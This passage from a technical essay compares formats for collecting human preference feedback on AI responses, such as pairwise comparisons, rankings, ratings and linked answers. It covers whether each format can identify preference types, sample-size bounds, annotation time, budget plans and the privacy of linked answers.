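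The case is weaker for rare, high-stakes prompts. Someone may ask only once about a dangerous combination of medicines, so the model has no earlier refusals to learn from, and asking what kind of refusal they prefer would be an odd way to begin. The model also learns little from ordinary use about responses it never gives, so a user who always gets short refusals may never reveal a preference for long ones.

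There are also reasons not to personalise fully. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Some decisions cannot vary from user to user. Wojtowicz and colleagues study, among other cases, the allocation of kidneys, where people disagree about which patients should have priority but a hospital needs one rule for everyone. Even if the developer knows each person's preferences perfectly, someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

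## The formats compared, and how to design a data collection

The table compares what each format can identify with unlimited data. "Every" means that a format strictly identifies the mixture, and "almost every" means that it does so generically.

| Format | Separates the test populations | Two types | $k$ types | Assumed model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per person | No | Almost every mixture, from five responses | Open for three or more | Bradley-Terry | Opposite preferences cancel |
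| Best of a set | No | Every mixture, from sets of two, three and four | Not every mixture unless sets reach $2k$ responses | Plackett-Luce | No record of the order below the best |
| Best of three or more, with known attributes | Not with these four responses | Every mixture | Every mixture | Linear rewards, Plackett-Luce noise | Attributes of text rarely vary freely |
| Ranking of $m$ responses | Yes, for all four | Every mixture, from $m=4$ | Almost every mixture of up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$ types, from $m=6$ | Plackett-Luce | Slow, with less care over low places |
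| Best and worst of four | Yes | Not every mixture | Not every mixture | Plackett-Luce | No record of the middle places |
| Different comparisons, linked | Yes, with two answers | Almost every mixture, with three answers | Almost every mixture, with $2\lceil\log_2 k\rceil+1$ answers | Independent answers within a type | Many people must share the same questions |
| One comparison, repeated | No | Three answers | $2k-1$ answers | Independent answers within a type | Memory, and only one topic |
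| One rating per person | No | Only the spread of opinion | Only the spread of opinion | Common scale | No record of which opinions go together |
| Three linked ratings, five levels | Yes | Almost every mixture | Almost every mixture of up to six types | Common scale, independent answers | Strict and generous raters look like types |
| One comparison with a strength label | Yes | Every mixture, if labels are exact | Every mixture, if labels are exact | Linear rewards, common unit | People differ on what "much better" means |
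| One timed comparison | Yes | Every mixture, in theory | Every mixture, in theory | Linear rewards, equal caution | Reading times vary |

Linked comparisons, full rankings and best-worst answers separate the test populations because they record which judgements the same person makes. If many people choose both A and C, the developer can see directly that these people like both short answers and short refusals.

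Pooled comparisons and best-of choices don't link several answers to the same person. They identify two types only because the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas fix how often people make each kind of mistake. The same is true of top-two rankings combined with pairs. As people become more consistent, all of these formats lose their evidence about the types, while linked answers and full rankings give clearer evidence. Strength labels and response times also work without linked answers, but strength labels require everyone to use the same unit, and response times require everyone to be equally cautious.

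Identifying types from noisy people's rankings relies on both independence and the Plackett-Luce formula, because the theorem for larger numbers of types uses the formula to make parts of one person's ranking independent. Identification from the same person's answers to unrelated prompts also requires independence, but not the formula.

Linked answers also make it easier to check the assumptions. Four linked comparisons give 15 independent frequencies, and two types have nine unknowns. That leaves six frequencies to test the fit, compared with one for pooled comparisons of five responses.

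### How many answers are enough

Saravanan and colleagues give the most explicit sample sizes for a practical decision. In their rule, the developer sets a threshold for $\alpha$, the probability of having no strict preference, and another for $\tau$, the persistent disagreement. If $\alpha$ is above its threshold, the developer asks a further question. Otherwise, the developer personalises if $\tau$ is above its threshold and averages out the noise if it is not.

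Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. To choose correctly on all $Q$ questions with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to collect, for each question,

$$n_R\ge\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_B\ge\frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_A\ge\frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta},$$

where $n_R$ counts repeat pairs, $n_B$ single answers and $n_A$ answers with the option to abstain. For 100 questions, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is about 9.4. Each question then needs about 30,000 repeat pairs, 120,000 single answers and 1,900 answers with abstention. The whole study would take 18 million answers.

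No real study needs that many. The bound requires errors below half the margin, although any error smaller than the margin leaves an estimate on the right side of its threshold. Halving the allowed error multiplies the numbers by four. The bound for $\tau$ also splits the allowed error equally between the repeat pairs and the single answers, as if both always erred in the worst direction together. This multiplies the number of repeat pairs by another factor of four. Finally, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded answers and gives larger numbers than the normal approximation.

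A standard-error calculation gives a more realistic figure. The developer can estimate $\tau$ from the repeat pairs alone, as the covariance between the two answers. With answers coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the standard error for $n$ pairs is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\mu^2)^2+4\mu^2\tau-\tau^2}{n}}\le\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

There are 200 estimates, two for each question. If each has at most a 0.025% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. A normally distributed estimate has a 0.025% chance of being off by more than 3.48 standard errors in a given direction, so a margin of 0.1 requires a standard error of at most $0.1/3.48=0.029$. This takes about 1,200 repeat pairs per question instead of 30,000, and no separate single answers. With a threshold of 0.15 for $\alpha$, about 230 answers with abstention are enough.

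Most developers could accept a weaker guarantee. If a 5% chance of error on each question is acceptable, about 270 repeat pairs are enough. The simulation by Saravanan and colleagues succeeded with at most 64, but its true values were 0.13 or 0.20 away from the thresholds. A developer who only wants to know whether persistent disagreement is common could collect 20 repeat pairs on each of 100 questions. If different people answer each question, the average of $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.02.

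Estimating $\mu$ from separate single answers and squaring it makes $\tau$ too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n_B$ on average, which needs correcting in small samples. With ten single answers on an evenly split question, this bias is 0.1, as large as the margin. Saravanan and colleagues also give an unbiased estimator.

### What longer questions cost

A ranking contains more information than a comparison but takes longer. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed online participants on two tasks, picking the most positive word from a list and ranking a whole list. Both tasks also involved marking words as positive or negative. After attention checks, the data included choices from 83 people and rankings from 63, and most people contributed to both. Choosing from $s$ words took about $4.0+0.63s$ seconds, and ranking them took about $4.4s-0.3$ seconds.

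| Task | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Choose from four words | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

The middle column comes from simulated annotators who taught a program to recognise positive words. Rankings needed far fewer answers than choices, but the two formats were about equally efficient once the time per answer was included. Information per second peaked at three options for choices but kept rising for rankings up to ten options, the longest list considered. These results concern a single classifier, so they do not show which format identifies preference types fastest.

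Single words take almost no time to read, but AI responses can take minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long responses, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Reading and forming a judgement evidently took up most of the time, so a second question about text someone has already read should add little. Images also take little effort to judge. *K-Sort Arena* (2024) recorded the effort of ten trained participants and found the extra work of judging four images instead of two acceptable.

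*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found, however, that annotators tend to skip the later parts of responses, and suggests adding comprehension questions about those parts. Annotators who are shown twice as many responses may therefore read less than twice as much. Most designs keep lists short for this reason and because memory is limited. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) cites a recommendation to compare no more than seven options.

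Reliability also varies within a ranking. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) reports that people generally rank their top choices more carefully than lower ones, whereas Plackett-Luce applies the same rule at every position. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013), people ranked four pictures by the number of dots. When the pictures differed by only three dots, accuracy fell markedly around the middle of the ranking, and people were more certain about the pictures with the most and the fewest dots.

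Careless ranking of the lowest places matters for the test populations because they differ only in the order of the bottom two responses. If everyone gets that order wrong 20% of the time, the share who give the ranking A-B-C-D falls from 50% to 40% in population 1 and rises from zero to 10% in population 2. The populations remain easy to tell apart, but a model that assumes people rank every place with equal care could misjudge how strong the preferences about refusals are.

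Ratings avoid long lists, but people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings and pairwise choices in expert judgements of aesthetic quality. Individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The rankings implied by pairwise choices agreed better with the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings). When choosing a format, a developer looking for types should give more weight to whether the same person gives the same answer twice than to agreement with the group, because real differences between people also lower agreement.

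Few studies compare formats over equal working time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave participants 21 minutes with each of two interfaces for judging simulated robots. The interface that showed groups of behaviours led to better robots than the pairwise interface in seven of ten sessions. If the two were equally good, the groupwise interface would still win at least seven sessions 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that showing groups works better, even for robots.

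### A budget of 30,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 comparisons. In the word study, ranking four items took about as long as three comparisons, so the same money would buy about 10,000 rankings. For long responses, where reading takes most of the time, it might buy 15,000, because ranking four responses requires as much reading as two comparisons.

| Plan | People | Two types | Four types |
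|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison each | 30,000 | Identifiable in almost every case, if Bradley-Terry holds exactly | Impossible with five responses, unproved with nine or more |
| Three linked comparisons each | 10,000 | Identifiable if the types differ on all three | Not identifiable |
| One ranking of four each | 10,000 | Always identifiable under Plackett-Luce | Not always identifiable |

With single comparisons, the developer could divide the answers evenly among the ten possible pairs of five responses, giving 3,000 per pair. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the pooled result for A against C was five percentage points lower than a single Bradley-Terry type predicts. With 3,000 answers per pair, that gap is 3.7 standard errors, so the developer would know that one type is not enough to explain the data. To find the two types, the developer would still have to recover nine unknowns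 from ten frequencies and assume that misclicks or habits had not produced the gap.

Three linked comparisons do much better when the types are clearly different. In the earlier population, split 30/70 with yes rates of 90% and 20%, the three-question calculation recovers the 30% share with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points from 10,000 people. If the two types instead say yes 65% and 35% of the time, the standard error grows to about 9 points. A sample of 10,000 is then enough to show that people differ, but not to determine how many belong to each type.

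With four types, three comparisons per person give only seven frequencies to determine 15 unknowns. The developer should ask 6,000 people for five comparisons each, which identifies almost every mixture of four types. Asking each person to choose the best of four options three times would also be enough, though each choice takes more reading than a comparison.

Rankings from a few dozen people are enough to separate the test populations if each response has ten times the weight of the next in a type's ranking. It can take far more rankings when types have mild preferences. In the first section's four-response example, it took about 173,000 for one informative frequency to stand out.

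The limit proved by Zhao and Xia means that rankings of four items cannot identify every mixture of four types. Such rankings give 23 frequencies for 15 unknowns, so most mixtures might still be identifiable, but nobody appears to have proved it. A fitted set of four types would therefore be open to the same doubt as the Irish voting blocs. Collecting three rankings from each of about 3,300 people, on different prompts, removes that doubt for almost every mixture. The only tradeoff is that the developer samples fewer people for the same budget.

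### Richer answers with a single preference model

A developer who finds no types may still benefit from richer feedback. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, ICLR 2026) introduces Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which extends DPO to data in which someone picks the best of several responses, or the best two in order. RCPO can use different choice models, including Plackett-Luce and a Mallows-type model that depends only on the order of the responses, not on how much better one is than another.

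They generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with an existing reward model and used the rankings to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The feedback came from one consistent reward model rather than from people, so there were no preference types to find. The table gives percentage win rates on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Another language model judged each answer against a reference answer, and the length-controlled figures adjust for the advantage of longer answers.

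| Training data | Choice model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (DPO) | Bradley-Terry | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Best of five | Plackett-Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Top two of five | Plackett-Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Best against worst | Mallows type | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
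| Best of five | Mallows type | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Top two of five | Mallows type | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |
| All ten pairs (DPO) | Bradley-Terry | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | Not reported |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer feedback, with a suitable choice model, improves alignment. On AlpacaEval, top-two data with the Mallows-type model beat ordinary DPO by 12.8 points. But 8.5 of those points came from changing the choice model on the same pairs, and only 4.3 from the richer data. Correcting for length removes most of the advantage, and on Arena-Hard the advantage disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge.

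Top-two training on roughly 40% of the data also performed about as well as DPO on all of it. This doesn't mean raters would have less to do for each prompt, because the DPO baseline used the best and worst of the same five responses, and collecting those pairs from people would also require showing them all five.

The clearest result is that splitting each ranking into all ten pairs gave the worst scores of the methods in the table and increased training time from 3.5 hours to 11.5. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* proves that estimates from whole rankings are more efficient in large samples, which is a theoretical reason to expect some loss from splitting. A developer should therefore store rankings whole, even if the first model trained on them assumes that everyone has the same preferences.

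### Design choices

The easiest improvement is to keep a pseudonymous identifier for each rater. This requires no extra work from raters. Without it, even if each person makes three comparisons, analysts can't tell which comparisons came from the same person and can only pool them.

Identifiers are of limited use unless people answer the same questions. If 10,000 people each answer three questions drawn at random from a pool of 100, about six people answer any given pair of questions, and almost every set of three is answered by no one. Everyone should therefore answer the same small set of core questions. These should come from different prompts, and from topics on which a pilot study found disagreement.

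One way to spend the 30,000 comparisons is to ask 3,000 people ten questions each:

- five core comparisons, enough for up to four types;
- one repeat of a core comparison, in a later session and with the responses in a new random order;
- four comparisons from a wider pool of 100.

In the 30/70 example, the core would give the types' shares with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points or less. The repeats would give the average persistent disagreement on the core with a standard error of about 0.02. Each question in the wider pool would have 120 answers, all from people whose core answers are known, which is enough to roughly estimate each type's preference on a new topic.

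Ten questions should not tire most people. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of questions approaches 20. The first few answers may be noisier too, so a short practice round helps. Randomising the order of the questions lets the developer measure both the early noise and the effect of fatigue.

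The budget should allow for lost answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which ten people repeated comparisons after three days, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete data, failed attention checks or other irregularities. It then tested models only on judgements of "much better", because "slightly better" had proved less consistent on repetition. This filter is reasonable for a test with clear answers, but it would distort an estimate of each type's share. If one type has milder preferences, the filter removes more of its answers, making that type look smaller.

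Raters should be able to abstain, with separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't judge". A single button would show the total share of people without a strict preference, but the developer needs to respond differently to a tie than to an unclear prompt. The developer should also record how often each person uses the buttons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators declared ties in between 0% and 26% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them may have been avoiding difficult choices, and others may have seen no difference.

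If the developer plans to personalise, at least some questions should offer four or more responses. Those responses need to differ in ways that matter to people, and some sets should leave out the popular options, for example by containing only refusals. For less divisive topics, comparisons are quicker and may be enough.

Finally, the developer should set aside some of each person's answers before fitting any types, then test whether a model that uses each person's type predicts those answers better than one model for everybody. If the two models disagree on 10% of the held-out comparisons, a two-percentage-point gain in accuracy reaches twice its standard error with about 1,000 held-out comparisons. Some held-out answers should come from a later session, so that a passing mood or choice of device isn't mistaken for a type. If the gain is close to zero, the developer has little reason to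 personalise by type, even if the fitted types look convincing.

### Privacy

Linked answers are more sensitive than pooled ones. Twenty yes-no answers can form over a million combinations, so one person's set may be unique even in a large study. Someone who knows a few of a colleague's answers could find the matching record and read the rest, which might include views on religion or politics. Replacing names with random identifiers does not prevent this.

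The developer can often publish counts instead of the full records. The three-question calculation uses only the counts of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three core comparisons, and with thousands of people each count is usually large. Five comparisons have 32 combinations, and rare ones may need to be merged or left out. The identifiers can then stay inside the organisation until it has finished its held-out tests.

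Adding noise offers stronger protection. Suppose the software replaces 30% of answers with coin tosses before storing them, so nobody can be certain that a recorded answer is genuine. As with random clicks, the three-question calculation still recovers the right shares. In the 30/70 example with 10,000 people, the standard error of the share rises from about 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points. The developer would need nearly eight times as many people to restore the original precision.
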